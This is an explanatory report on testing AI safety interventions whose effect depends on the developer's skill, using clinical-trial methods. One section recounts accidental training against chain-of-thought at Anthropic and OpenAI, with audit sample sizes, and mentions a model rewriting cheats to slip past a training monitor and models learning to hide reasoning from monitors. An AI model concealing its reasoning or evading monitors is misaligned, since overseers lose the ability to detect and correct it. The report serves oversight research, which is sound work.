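# How to test AI safety interventions whose effect depends on the developer's skill

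## What makes a safety intervention depend on skill, and how drug trials work

An AI safety intervention is anything a developer does to make an AI system safer. Some interventions are finished products that other companies can download and run as they are, such as a small program that screens a chatbot's answers for dangerous content. Others are instructions, such as a recipe for training a model, a rule about what the training process may reward, or a review in which people attack a model to find its weak points. The person, team or company that carries out the instructions (the implementer) may do it well or badly. A test of such an intervention measures the combined effect of the instructions and the implementer, and separating the two takes some care in the design.

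Researchers in surgery, psychotherapy and social programme evaluation have worked on this problem for decades. Drug trials largely avoid it because a tablet has the same contents whoever hands it over. Most people's idea of a proper test comes from drug trials, so anyone who wants to use drug-trial methods to test a training recipe needs to know the assumptions behind them.

### Six developers, one recipe

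In an invented example, a researcher publishes a training recipe against sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user against the facts. Six developers, A to F, each apply it to their own model and measure how often the model gives in to a user's false claim, with and without the recipe. They use enough test questions that chance error hardly matters. The failure rate falls by 25 percentage points at A, 20 at B, 14 at C, 10 at D and 5 at E, but rises by 2 at F. The mean fall across all six is 12 points, and the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their mean, is about 10.

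"A 12-point improvement" is a correct summary, and it describes none of the six. How much that matters depends on who is reading.

A regulator considering making the recipe compulsory cares about users, but the plain mean counts every developer equally, however many users it has. If F serves half of all users and the other five developers serve a tenth each, the average user gets a fall of 6.4 points. If A serves half and F a tenth, the average user gets a fall of 17.2 points. The regulator would also want to know that the rule would force one of the six developers to make its model slightly worse.

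The mean is a seventh developer's best single guess of the effect it would get, but not a good one. If effects across developers follow roughly a bell curve, the standard 95% range for one new result, given six earlier ones, is 12 ± 2.57 × 9.9 × √(1 + 1/6), or about −15 to 39 points. The seventh developer needs facts about A and F to tell which of them it resembles.

The recipe's author wants to improve the recipe, but a mean of 12 is compatible with two different problems. F may have carried it out badly, in which case the author should write clearer instructions or train F's staff. Or F may have followed it exactly and it doesn't work on F's kind of model, in which case the recipe itself needs changing.

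Surgical statisticians are familiar with this problem. Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning*, work through a hypothetical comparison between an older operation and a newer one that does worse in a novice's hands and better in an expert's. With that relationship held fixed, the average result depends on who operates. It favours the older operation if most patients would get a novice, shows no difference if most would get a surgeon of middling experience, and favours the newer operation if most would get an expert. Surgeons also gain experience during the trial and after it, so the average can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it.

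Corrigan and colleagues would rather estimate the effect separately at each level of experience, which statisticians call a conditional average treatment effect. This changes the estimand, the exact quantity a test is meant to estimate, which must now specify who applies the intervention. The researchers warn that experienced surgeons may see different patients from novices, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if a given patient went to a different surgeon. Similarly, developer A may have had a better team than developer F, or just a model that was easier to fix.

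### Products and procedures

In *A defense of surgical procedures regulation*, Andreoletti and Bina (2022) point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires two full randomised trials before a company may sell a new drug, while no comparable authority approves new operations, because the agency may examine only products and surgery counts as medical practice. A patient with lower back pain may therefore have to choose between a painkiller that went through rigorous trials and an operation that was never tested in one. Andreoletti and Bina find this double standard hard to defend, and they are probably right about the ethics. But products and procedures do differ in a way that matters for how a test is designed.

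A product is the same wherever people use it. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) states this formally as consistency, which means that if patient i receives treatment t, the observed outcome Yᵢ equals Yᵢ(t), the outcome that patient would have under t. This requires every realistic way of delivering t to have the same effect on the patient. The paper gives a fixed-dose pill as an example of a treatment that comes in only one form. Its examples of violations include an operation whose result depends strongly on the clinician's skill. For a training recipe, Yᵢ(t) would have to become Yᵢ(t, k), where k is the implementer. The average effect is then the sum of wₖΔₖ over all implementers, where Δₖ is the effect for implementer k and wₖ is that implementer's share of the cases. The regulator's figures of 6.4 and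 17.2 come from the same six values of Δₖ with different weights.

If a trial doesn't record which version of a treatment each person received, the treatment's effect may have no definite value. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) describes an imaginary trial that randomly assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week or not to cycle, and counts who loses five pounds. Unknown to the researcher, some rides are hilly and others flat, and some people would lose the weight only on hilly rides, others only on flat ones. The measured effect of cycling therefore depends on how many people got each kind of ride and on how many would respond differently to the two. Randomisation doesn't solve this, because the rides vary within the cycling arm (an arm is one of the conditions a trial compares). The researcher can split cycling into two treatments, but results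 for a more narrowly defined treatment apply to fewer cases. Schwartz and colleagues think that every study violates, to some extent, the assumption that a treatment has only one version, so it is more useful to ask how badly a study violates it. In this report's invented example, "applied the recipe" covers six versions.

An operation can clearly vary in many ways. *Interventions in randomised controlled trials in surgery* (Blencowe, Brown and colleagues, 2015) breaks one down into its components (cutting, dissecting, removing, closing), the accompanying care (such as the anaesthetic), the setting, and the operator's skill. It cites a systematic review in which 30% of surgical trials reported nothing about the intervention beyond its name. A name specifies a drug much more fully than it specifies an operation. The guideline for reporting randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*,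 has separate lists of what to report for each kind of treatment. The drug list includes name, manufacturer, dose, route and timing, but nothing about the person who gives the drug. The surgery list includes the operators' background and expertise, and whether anyone checked that they followed the protocol.

AI safety interventions fall at different points between the pill and the operation in how much they leave to the implementer. The order below is based on judgement rather than measurement.

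- A released classifier that developers run unchanged is closest to the pill. Everyone has the same program and, if the release fixes it, the same threshold for blocking an answer.
- Data filtering removes unwanted documents, for instance on building weapons, before a model trains on the rest. With a published filter and a fixed cut-off it is nearly a product. A developer who has to build the filter must decide what counts as unwanted and how much harmless text to lose along with it.
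- Preference training collects judgements, from people or from another model, about which of two answers is better, and adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. The developer writes the raters' instructions, checks their work, sets the strength of the adjustment and decides when to stop. Suppose the sycophancy recipe is of this kind: raters who enjoy flattery could produce a result like F's.
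- A rule about reward design might forbid developers to score the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This one is awkward to place. The rule is a single sentence, identical everywhere, but each developer still has to build a reward that obeys it, and a careless design can let the forbidden material back in, say by scoring final answers that repeat the reasoning.
- Human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can repair what they find, is closest to surgery. The written instructions might fill a page. The rest is the ability of the attackers and of whoever does the repairs.

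How much an intervention depends on the developer's skill can change. An author who releases the training code and comparison data turns part of a recipe into a product, while a developer who retrains a released classifier makes its effect depend more on their own skill.

### How a blinded drug trial works

Suppose a doctor gives a new painkiller to twenty patients, and a month later most of them feel better. The drug may have worked, but pain also often fades by itself. The doctor may have picked patients who were likely to recover anyway. The patients may feel better because they expected to, and the doctor may have written "improved" in the doubtful cases because he or she hoped the drug would work.

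A second arm of patients who do not get the drug controls for pain that fades by itself, because it fades in both arms. But if the doctor chooses which patients get the drug, the healthier ones may end up on it. Randomisation removes this selection bias by assigning patients by chance. On average, it balances the arms on everything that affects recovery, including factors nobody has thought of. It also lets statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see.

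Randomisation only works if the person enrolling patients cannot foresee the next assignment. A doctor who knows that the next place is in the comparison arm can hold back a patient who seems to need the drug. Researchers guard against this by keeping the sequence with a third party or in sealed envelopes, which is called allocation concealment. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trials with poor or unclear concealment reported larger effects than trials with adequate concealment.

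Patients' expectations could still differ between the arms, so the comparison arm gets a placebo, an inert copy of the drug. Patients in both arms then take something and hope for the same benefit. The placebo has to be convincing, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists the usual ways to make it so: matching capsules and bottles, flavouring to mask a taste, and the "double dummy", which uses more than one placebo when two treatments cannot be made to look alike.

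Blinding means keeping people in the trial from knowing which arm a case belongs to, and it guards against a different error for each group of people:

- Patients who know they have the new drug may report more improvement, and patients who know they don't may drop out or look for other treatment.
- Clinicians who know may offer extra care or encouragement to one arm.
- Assessors who know may score a borderline case in the direction they hope for. The danger is greatest with outcomes like pain and small with outcomes like death.
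- Analysts who know can pick the time point or the outcome that flatters the drug.

The label "double blind" doesn't specify which of these groups were blinded. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 200 trials labeled double blind. Across those trials, researchers had blinded 18 different combinations of people.

### What the drug trial takes for granted

If all of this holds, and the difference between the arms is too large to be due to chance, the drug caused it. This reasoning is very strong, but it depends on conditions that drug researchers seldom need to think about, because pills more or less guarantee them.

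Drug trials rely on a constant dose, meaning the protocol prescribes the same amount of the same substance to everyone in the drug arm. An intervention that depends on skill doesn't have a constant dose, because a developer who follows the recipe half-heartedly delivers a smaller dose under the same name, and the dose also changes as the developer improves with practice.

Drug trials also assume that providers are interchangeable, so it makes no difference which nurse or doctor hands over the tablets. This assumption fails when an intervention depends on skill, because developer A's engineers are part of what A's model received. Medical outcomes can also vary with the provider's experience. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a systematic review in which about 70% of 135 trials linked better outcomes to care providers who treated more cases.

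The drug trial also relies on many independent patients. When the result depends on skill, cases handled by the same implementer are not independent, because they share that implementer's strengths and mistakes. Cook (2009), in *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, notes that patients of the same surgeon tend to have more similar outcomes than patients of different surgeons, and that surgical trials in principle need larger samples for this reason. The problem is more extreme in the AI case. Ten thousand test questions can measure the result for F's model very precisely, but they all test one team's single attempt at the recipe, and the six developers together supply six such attempts.

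### The two classic difficulties

Writers on surgical trials have long debated these issues. Andreoletti and Bina group the methodological objections into two kinds: researchers can't standardise an operation as they can a pill, and they can't blind the surgeon. They think both objections have force but neither is decisive. Even the least optimistic review they cite concluded that well-designed randomised trials could in principle settle 40% of treatment questions about surgical procedures.

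Standardising surgery is difficult partly because surgeons improve with practice. Cook describes a randomised comparison of two operations for stomach cancer that found more complications after the newer one, contrary to earlier studies. Critics replied that the surgeons were still learning the newer operation, so the trial hadn't tested how well it works once surgeons have mastered it. They may be right, but a defender of any new procedure that does badly can make the same argument, and an average over all the surgeons can't show whether it is correct.

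Andreoletti and Bina offer several replies: begin with a practice period and exclude its results, plan in advance to check whether surgeons improve during the trial, describe the essential steps closely enough for others to repeat them, or admit only surgeons above a certain level of skill. The last is popular, but Corrigan and colleagues have the best objection to it. A trial limited to experts shows how well the operation works when experts perform it, which is of little use where most patients will have a less expert surgeon. If the invented recipe had been given only to developers A and B, say because both had long experience with similar recipes, the mean would have been 22.5 points, which would be accurate for developers like them but badly misleading for E.

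Surgeons can't be blinded in a trial because they know which operation they are performing. *Randomised clinical trials in surgery* describes the risk that surgeons will take extra care over the procedure they want to promote. The same risk arises when a developer's engineers know which model is getting the new recipe and which is the comparison.

Surgeons cannot be blinded to the operation they perform, but assessors usually can be, and patients often can. Cook suspects that many surgical researchers wrongly conclude that blinding anyone else is pointless because the surgeon cannot be blinded. In one trial of two ways of removing the gallbladder, every patient got the same dressing, so that neither the patients nor the staff caring for them could tell which operation had been done. Some trials go further and give the comparison group a sham operation, which involves only an incision. Andreoletti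 and Bina accept a trial in which only the surgeon knows which operation each patient had, provided that after operating, the surgeon leaves the care, assessment and analysis to people who don't know.

Dividing the work this way protects the measurement of the outcome, and an AI developer can do the same by giving unlabelled answers to outside graders. It doesn't correct for any extra care a surgeon or an engineer put into the favoured arm, because that care is already part of the treatment when an assessor sees the result.

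## Defining the intervention and checking that it was carried out

The six developers in the invented sycophancy example got effects between −2 and 25 points. The right way to average those effects depends on what the trial is for, so somebody has to decide that first. Drug researchers now write that decision down as an estimand, and medicines regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada and several other countries require one in applications. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) lists its five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome measured on each participant, the summary used to compare the arms (such as a difference in means), and the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event is something that happens after randomisation and changes what a result means or whether there is one, such as a patient stopping the tablets or a developer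 dropping the recipe halfway through training.

People often leave out the intercurrent events, and readers can then mistake which question a trial answered. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab in which some patients stopped the drug early or needed rescue treatment. The analysts called their method "intention to treat", which readers normally take to mean that every patient is counted in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they went on to take. But the analysts treated all measurements after a patient stopped as missing, and their statistical model in effect filled the gaps with the scores those patients would have had if they had carried on. They therefore estimated the effect of dupilumab in people who never stop taking it.

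The two most relevant ways to handle an intercurrent event here are a "treatment policy" strategy, where researchers count the event as part of the treatment, and a "hypothetical" strategy, where they estimate what would have happened without it. Kahan and colleagues illustrate the choice with FLO-ELA, a trial of a heart monitor that guides how much fluid patients get during emergency bowel surgery. Some clinicians in the monitor arm would never switch it on, and others would use it wrongly. The researchers counted both problems as part of the monitor's effect because the trial's purpose was to learn what the monitor does in ordinary hospitals, where the same problems will occur.

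### In whose hands

The same choice comes up with a training recipe, and the answer depends on who will use the result.

The recipe's author, or a funder deciding whether to pay for more work on it, needs to know the recipe's effect when experts use it, which in the invented example is the 22.5 points at A and B. If the recipe has no effect even there, it is hardly worth trying elsewhere. Corrigan and colleagues have doubts about experts-only trials, but they accept one as proof of concept and as a reason to run a more inclusive trial.

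A developer with no special experience who is choosing between this recipe and a rival one needs to know what effect a typical developer would get. That effect is 12 points if the six are a fair sample of developers.

A regulator instead needs to know the effect of requiring or recommending the recipe. Some developers will ignore a recommendation, and some will meet a requirement with as little work as they can. If the regulator makes the recipe compulsory, and D and E, short of staff, carry out a minimal version that achieves half of what they managed before, the average fall is 10.75 points. If the regulator only recommends the recipe and only A, B and C adopt it, the average over all six is 9.8. If every developer tries it and only F drops it, after seeing its model get worse, the average is 12.3, slightly better than the 12 points when all six follow the recipe fully.

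To find out which of these would happen, researchers would have to randomise the requirement itself, telling some developers that they must use the recipe and telling others nothing. They would also have to count every developer in its assigned arm, whatever it then does, and leave the developers alone during the trial. Kahan and colleagues point out that a treatment-policy estimate reflects routine practice only if the intercurrent events in the trial would also occur in routine practice. If the recipe's author advises every developer throughout the trial, D and E have no chance to cut corners, and the regulator won't learn what they would do unsupervised.

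A trial like that randomises whole companies, each with many models or users. The *CRT-Estimands Framework* adapts the five parts to trials that randomise groups such as hospitals. Researchers using it define the population of groups as well as of individuals, state how the summary weights them, and plan for intercurrent events at both levels. For example, a company might pull out of the trial (group level), or one of its models might skip a training stage by mistake (individual level).

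The effect F would have had if it had carried out the intervention properly is a hypothetical estimand. Kahan and colleagues want anyone who uses one to specify how the event, here F's poor implementation, would have been avoided. A might have lent F two engineers, or F might have had six more months or hired better raters, and each of these could give a different result. The trial's own data also can't confirm the assumptions behind such an estimate.

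### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

Medical researchers distinguish explanatory trials, which test whether an intervention can work under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it does work under usual ones. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, worry that researchers who want to inform a practical decision often choose an explanatory design without meaning to. To help a trial team notice this, their tool has the team state the trial's purpose, then score its design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) on nine domains: eligibility, recruitment, setting, organisation, flexibility of delivery, flexibility of adherence, follow-up, primary outcome and primary analysis. The team then changes the design wherever a score doesn't fit the purpose.

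Organisation and flexibility of delivery are the domains that deal with the implementer. Organisation covers the expertise and resources behind the intervention. Loudon and colleagues give a score of 1 to a trial of gentler ventilation for patients with acute lung failure, which ran in ten academic centres with extra staff and equipment. Doctors later had trouble applying its result in ordinary practice. Loudon and colleagues give a 5 to a trial of early lens surgery for glaucoma, in which fully qualified eye surgeons worked in their usual clinics with no additional training.

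Flexibility of delivery is how much freedom the protocol gives the implementer. A trial of a drug infusion during caesarean sections, with a detailed protocol and a form for recording violations, scores 2. A trial of cognitive behavioural therapy scores 5, which seems generous because selected experts delivered the therapy under regular supervision. Loudon and colleagues give it that score because independent assessors had judged the therapists representative of the health service's staff, and because nobody made the therapists follow a script.

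When the inventors of a training recipe test it on their own model, the trial is about as explanatory as it can be on both domains. That is fine as long as nobody uses the result to predict what the recipe will do across an industry. A pragmatic trial would include any developer that a rule would cover, provide the published instructions, and let the existing staff apply them without further help.

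If the effect depends on additional training or equipment, Loudon and colleagues say the protocol should list it as a component of the intervention, and then it no longer counts against the organisation score. Suppose the sycophancy recipe works only after its author has spent a week training the developer's engineers. Then that training is part of the recipe, and a regulator who requires the recipe has to find a way to provide the training to every developer.

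A trial that uses PRECIS-2 must still specify its estimand. Kahan and colleagues note that "pragmatic" and "explanatory" each cover several different effects. For example, the averages of 10.75, 9.8 and 12.3 above are all pragmatic.

### Writing the recipe down

Papers often describe interventions in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues (2014), in *Better reporting of interventions*, cite an analysis in which 67% of descriptions of drug interventions were rated adequate, against 29% for non-drug interventions. Another study found that 39% of 137 non-drug interventions were adequately described in the published record, and this rose to only 59% after the researchers wrote to the authors. Materials such as training manuals and leaflets were missing most often.

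Hoffmann and colleagues' remedy is a twelve-item checklist called TIDieR (Template for Intervention Description and Replication). They wrote it for medicine, but most of it applies easily to a training recipe. The entry below and the sycophancy recipe it describes are both invented.

| TIDieR item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Brief name | Opinion-blind preference training |
| 2. Why | Raters may favour answers that agree with the user. If raters can't see what the user believes, agreement earns the model nothing. |
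| 3. Materials | 20,000 questions, each with an opinion stated by the user; instructions for raters; the training code. All have version numbers and a permanent address. |
| 4. Procedures | The model writes two answers to each question. Software removes the user's opinion from the question and from both answers. Raters pick the more accurate answer. The developer trains the model towards the answers they pick. |
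| 5. Who provided | An engineer who has completed at least one earlier run of preference training; raters who score 90% or more on a 50-question test of factual accuracy. |
| 6. How | Raters work alone through a web page, three to each comparison. |
| 7. Where | After general instruction training and before any other safety training. |
| 8. When and how much | One pass through all the questions, with the strength of the adjustment inside a stated range; about 400 hours of staff time. |
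| 9. Tailoring | The developer may translate the questions, replace up to a fifth of them with its own, and use up to five trial runs to choose its settings. |
| 10. Modifications | Developer C changed its rating firm in week three, after a third of the raters failed the accuracy test. |
| 11. How well (planned) | An outside auditor reads 300 random comparisons at each developer and counts those that still reveal the user's opinion. |
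| 12. How well (actual) | Developer A: 2 of 300. Developer F: 61 of 300. |

The "where" item changes most. For an operation, it means the kind of hospital. For a training recipe, the stage of training at which it is applied probably matters more than the physical location, because later training can undo the effects of earlier training.

Item 2 helps other developers tell the essential components from incidental ones, such as the colour of a capsule in Hoffmann and colleagues' example. An essential component, which researchers sometimes call an "active ingredient", is one the intervention would not work without. In the invented recipe, hiding the user's opinion is essential and the layout of the web page presumably isn't. Authors can be wrong about which components are essential, but they can check by removing one at a time and measuring what happens. Until they have done so, it is safer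 to treat a doubtful component as essential.

Item 9 records tailoring, which is variation the author planned, and item 10 records modification, which is variation nobody planned. The distinction matters when judging whether developer F followed the recipe. Translating the questions into Portuguese would be tailoring, so F would still have followed the recipe, but skipping the accuracy test because raters were hard to find would be a modification.

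A developer also needs to know the minimum it must do to claim it used the recipe. TIDieR has no separate item for this, so the author has to add it, preferably with numbers. For the invented recipe, the minimum standard might be that no more than 3% of comparisons reveal the user's opinion, that the model trains on at least 90% of the questions, and that the developer does at most five trial runs. The author should set these limits before seeing any outcomes. Otherwise, the author could dismiss any bad result by deciding afterwards that the developer hadn't used the recipe.

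Some trials also set a standard for the implementer. In one that Hoffmann and colleagues quote, health workers practised lifestyle counselling on trained actors, and three independent assessors listened to the tapes. Only those who reached the agreed standard could counsel patients in the trial. Blencowe and colleagues list similar entry requirements for surgeons, such as a minimum number of operations a year. Whether to set such a standard depends mostly on the estimand. It is appropriate for estimating the effect when experts carry out the intervention, but it makes a trial unsuitable for estimating the effect of a general rule.

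The comparison arm needs its own description. Hoffmann and colleagues reject "usual care" as a description, because an intervention looks better when the comparison group gets very little. For therapy delivered over the internet, *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* counts the whole regimen in each arm as the treatment, including any other medicines patients may take. The online programme is typically only the main part of that regimen. For a developer, the regimen includes all the model's other safety training.

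### Fidelity

Items 11 and 12 are about fidelity, which Hoffmann and colleagues define as the degree to which an intervention happened in the way the investigators intended. Counting the pills left in the bottle is a useful check for a drug, but for talking therapy someone has to review the sessions. In one trial they quote, researchers taped the sessions and had 80 of the tapes rated on two scales, one for the quality of the cognitive therapy and one for adherence to the protocol. They chose tapes from early and late in the trial because the way therapists deliver treatment can change over time. In another trial, two psychologists rated transcripts of 40 online sessions, with at least one patient picked at random for every therapist. Their mean ratings were 31 and 32 out of a possible 72, which a reader could not have inferred from a statement that patients had "received cognitive behavioural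 therapy".

In the invented table, 61 of F's 300 comparisons showed raters what the user believed, so F had not met the minimum standard. This helps the author tell whether F carried out the recipe badly or the recipe didn't suit F's model. The model may also have been a difficult one, and whether F's result can be adjusted for incomplete delivery is a question for the analysis. But the author now knows that the comparisons should be fixed first.

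### A rule that two companies broke by accident

Two of the largest AI companies have recently supplied a real case. It concerns a rule that looks too simple to get wrong.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Developers call one attempt an episode or a trajectory. The score may come from ordinary code or from a grader, a second model that reads the attempt and marks it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. But if the score also depends on the reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out anything that would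 lower the score. This is the reason for the rule that the reward must not depend on the chain of thought.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, contains what amounts to a TIDieR item 12. Anthropic writes that it does not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. First, it used tools with access to the reasoning to filter some early training data based on transcripts from previous models. Second, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in a number of training environments (sets of tasks with their scoring code). The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know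 how much this changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

This had happened before, as the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought). A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, training had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. The Opus 4 case was a failure of definition, because staff can't follow a rule faithfully when they don't know whether it applies.

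OpenAI then found the same kind of mistake in its own training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a response to OpenAI's post on the subject, reports that graders could read the chain of thought in some of the training of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. Redwood could not tell whether this was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion of it, and took the more cautious reading.

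OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector for this kind of training and running it on past training runs. Anthropic reports its error in a section on training that doesn't explain how staff found it. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody had the job of checking them all.

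Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this pressure. The evidence looked reasonable, since OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their own misbehaviour in their reasoning, and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard on the problem. But a model's behaviour is an outcome, and a good outcome doesn't establish that the developer carried out the intervention as intended. To check that, someone has to look at what the reward code received.

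### How many samples an audit needs

Redwood Research estimates that auditing 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error. If a share *p* of episodes breaks the rule and an auditor draws *n* at random, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 8% and *n* at 100, this is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 99.98%, which supports the estimate.

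| Share of episodes breaking the rule | Chance that 100 samples catch at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last column is close to 3 divided by *p*. By the same rule, an auditor who reads 100 random episodes and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily have passed such an audit. An error rate below 3% may still be harmful, because as little as 2% of conflicting data can undo a training intervention.

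Assuming each sample takes two minutes to read, 100 samples take a little over three hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would take a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. This labour costs little compared with training such a model. Redwood adds the condition that the person reading the samples must know to look for exposed reasoning. An auditor who recognises only half the violations they read needs twice as many samples.

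Targeted sampling can find rare errors with far fewer samples than purely random sampling. A bug in an environment's scoring code usually affects every episode from that environment. A developer with 1,000 environments could therefore expose such a bug by reading one episode from each, however rarely the environment comes up, while purely random sampling might need 30,000 samples. Errors can also cluster in time, as the earlier Opus 4.6 error did. If an error with an overall rate of 0.01% fell entirely within the last 1% of training, its rate there would be 1%, and about 300 samples from that period would give a 95% chance of catching it. Redwood similarly suggests focusing some audits on the most influential parts of training.

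Redwood also describes an automated check that works at scale. It takes a random trajectory, changes only the chain of thought, and scores it again. If the score changes more than it does when the grader scores the same input twice, the reward depends on the chain of thought.

A grader that receives the chain of thought but ignores it passes the test of altered reasoning and fails an inspection of its inputs. It violates the minimum standard if the standard is worded as "the reward code must not receive the chain of thought", but not if it is worded as "the reward must not depend on it". The first wording is stricter and much easier to verify, because it only requires looking at the grader's input. Anthropic's 8% figure measures access to the chain of thought.

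A developer should measure how often its check misses problems, whichever check it uses. Anthropic did this for a different kind of check, an automated monitor that looks for cheating during training. Staff ran the monitor on a varied set of known cheats, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to rate each as a severe issue. It did not reliably catch a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the caught cheats for up to ten rounds, with access to the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of these fell below the threshold for a severe issue. They considered this second test unrealistically harsh because they don't train against the monitor. A developer could test a fidelity audit in a similar way by planting a few environments with exposed reasoning and seeing whether the auditor finds them.

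### What the mistake did to the models

An audit shows how often a developer broke the rule, but not how much harm this caused. OpenAI later investigated the harm, and Redwood Research reviewed an early draft of the results and discussed them with OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI first compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. So any effect of the chain of thought on the reward was too small to distinguish from ordinary grading noise.

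OpenAI then checked the trained models. Their monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can detect things about a model from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the score had not worsened. Repeating the training is the closest of these checks to a controlled experiment, but OpenAI did not do it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

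OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, to learn how much pressure would change various properties of the reasoning. The amounts it tried were not enough to change these properties, and all but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake probably did little damage. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying these models that the news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The tests could still have missed a very narrow effect. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalized it only there. Over training, the model could learn to stop mentioning it, while the monitorability score and the average agreement between graders hardly changed.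 If the grader was used in 1.5% of trajectories, this would involve about 15 trajectories in every million. (Redwood gives 150 in a million, which is ten times too many for those percentages.) Redwood puts the chance that the training taught the models to hide something of this sort at perhaps 3%. Knowing the total amount of training might settle the question, but OpenAI treats that figure as commercially sensitive.

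How convincing OpenAI's post is depends on how much the reader trusts the company. Redwood finds the post very reasonable if the reader assumes that the missing details would support it, but not at all convincing if the reader assumes that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure. The second assumption is harsh for a company that disclosed the problem voluntarily, but it is a fair standard for a regulator, who will sometimes have to judge developers that don't disclose their problems.

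Redwood thanks OpenAI for publishing, sharing the draft early, and adding answers to the reviewers' most important questions, and it hopes the new detection system will prevent a repeat. It praises Anthropic for reporting openly enough that outsiders could criticise it. It also points out that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, so these errors are not a fair sample of how carefully the company carries out the measures it cares about most. Redwood still thinks Anthropic should have changed its procedures when it found an earlier error of this kind in training Opus 4.6.

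Redwood also doubts that the rule is sufficient. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on any habits of concealment. Training that scores only the final answer can also affect the reasoning. Redwood thinks it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. If so, a developer could keep the chain of thought out of every reward and still get reasoning that hides what a monitor needs to see.

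## Measuring how much results differ between implementers

Two developers can pass a fidelity audit and still get different results from the same recipe. One may have better engineers, or it may have had a lucky training run. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training data, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Repeating the training with a new seed produces a somewhat different model.

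Before the main trial, researchers can run a small pilot to find out how much of the difference between implementers would remain if everyone repeated the work. Several implementers each carry out the intervention several times, and the researchers separate the variation between implementers from the variation between each implementer's own runs. If most of the variation is between implementers, the main trial needs many implementers, and extra runs by each one will barely help.

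Researchers who don't measure how much results differ between implementers can credit an intervention with effects that came from its implementers. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* cites a reanalysis of a depression trial run by the US National Institute of Mental Health. Among severely depressed patients, one psychotherapy had seemed to work better than another, but the difference disappeared once the analysts accounted for differences between therapists.

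### Why one run per team is not enough

In the invented sycophancy example, developers A to F each applied the recipe once, and their results had a standard deviation of about 10 points. So far, each result has stood for that developer's true effect, but with only one run per developer, no statistical method can tell how much of the spread is luck, however many test questions the developers use. If a developer who repeated the whole procedure would typically land about 10 points from its own long-run average, six equally skilled developers would produce a spread like this by luck. If repeating the procedure always gave the same result, the whole spread would reflect real differences between developers.

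In a second invented example, six other developers, P to U, each apply the recipe three times, using a new seed for each run. Their first runs give the same six results as those of developers A to F. The table shows the fall in the model's failure rate, in percentage points.

| Developer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | 16 | 1 | 14 |
| Q | 20 | 41 | 20 | 27 |
| R | 14 | 3 | −11 | 2 |
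| S | 10 | 34 | 25 | 23 |
| T | 5 | 24 | 4 | 11 |
| U | −2 | 5 | −18 | −5 |

P looks like the most skilled developer after one run, with S fourth, but after three runs P's average is well behind those of Q and S.

### Splitting the variance

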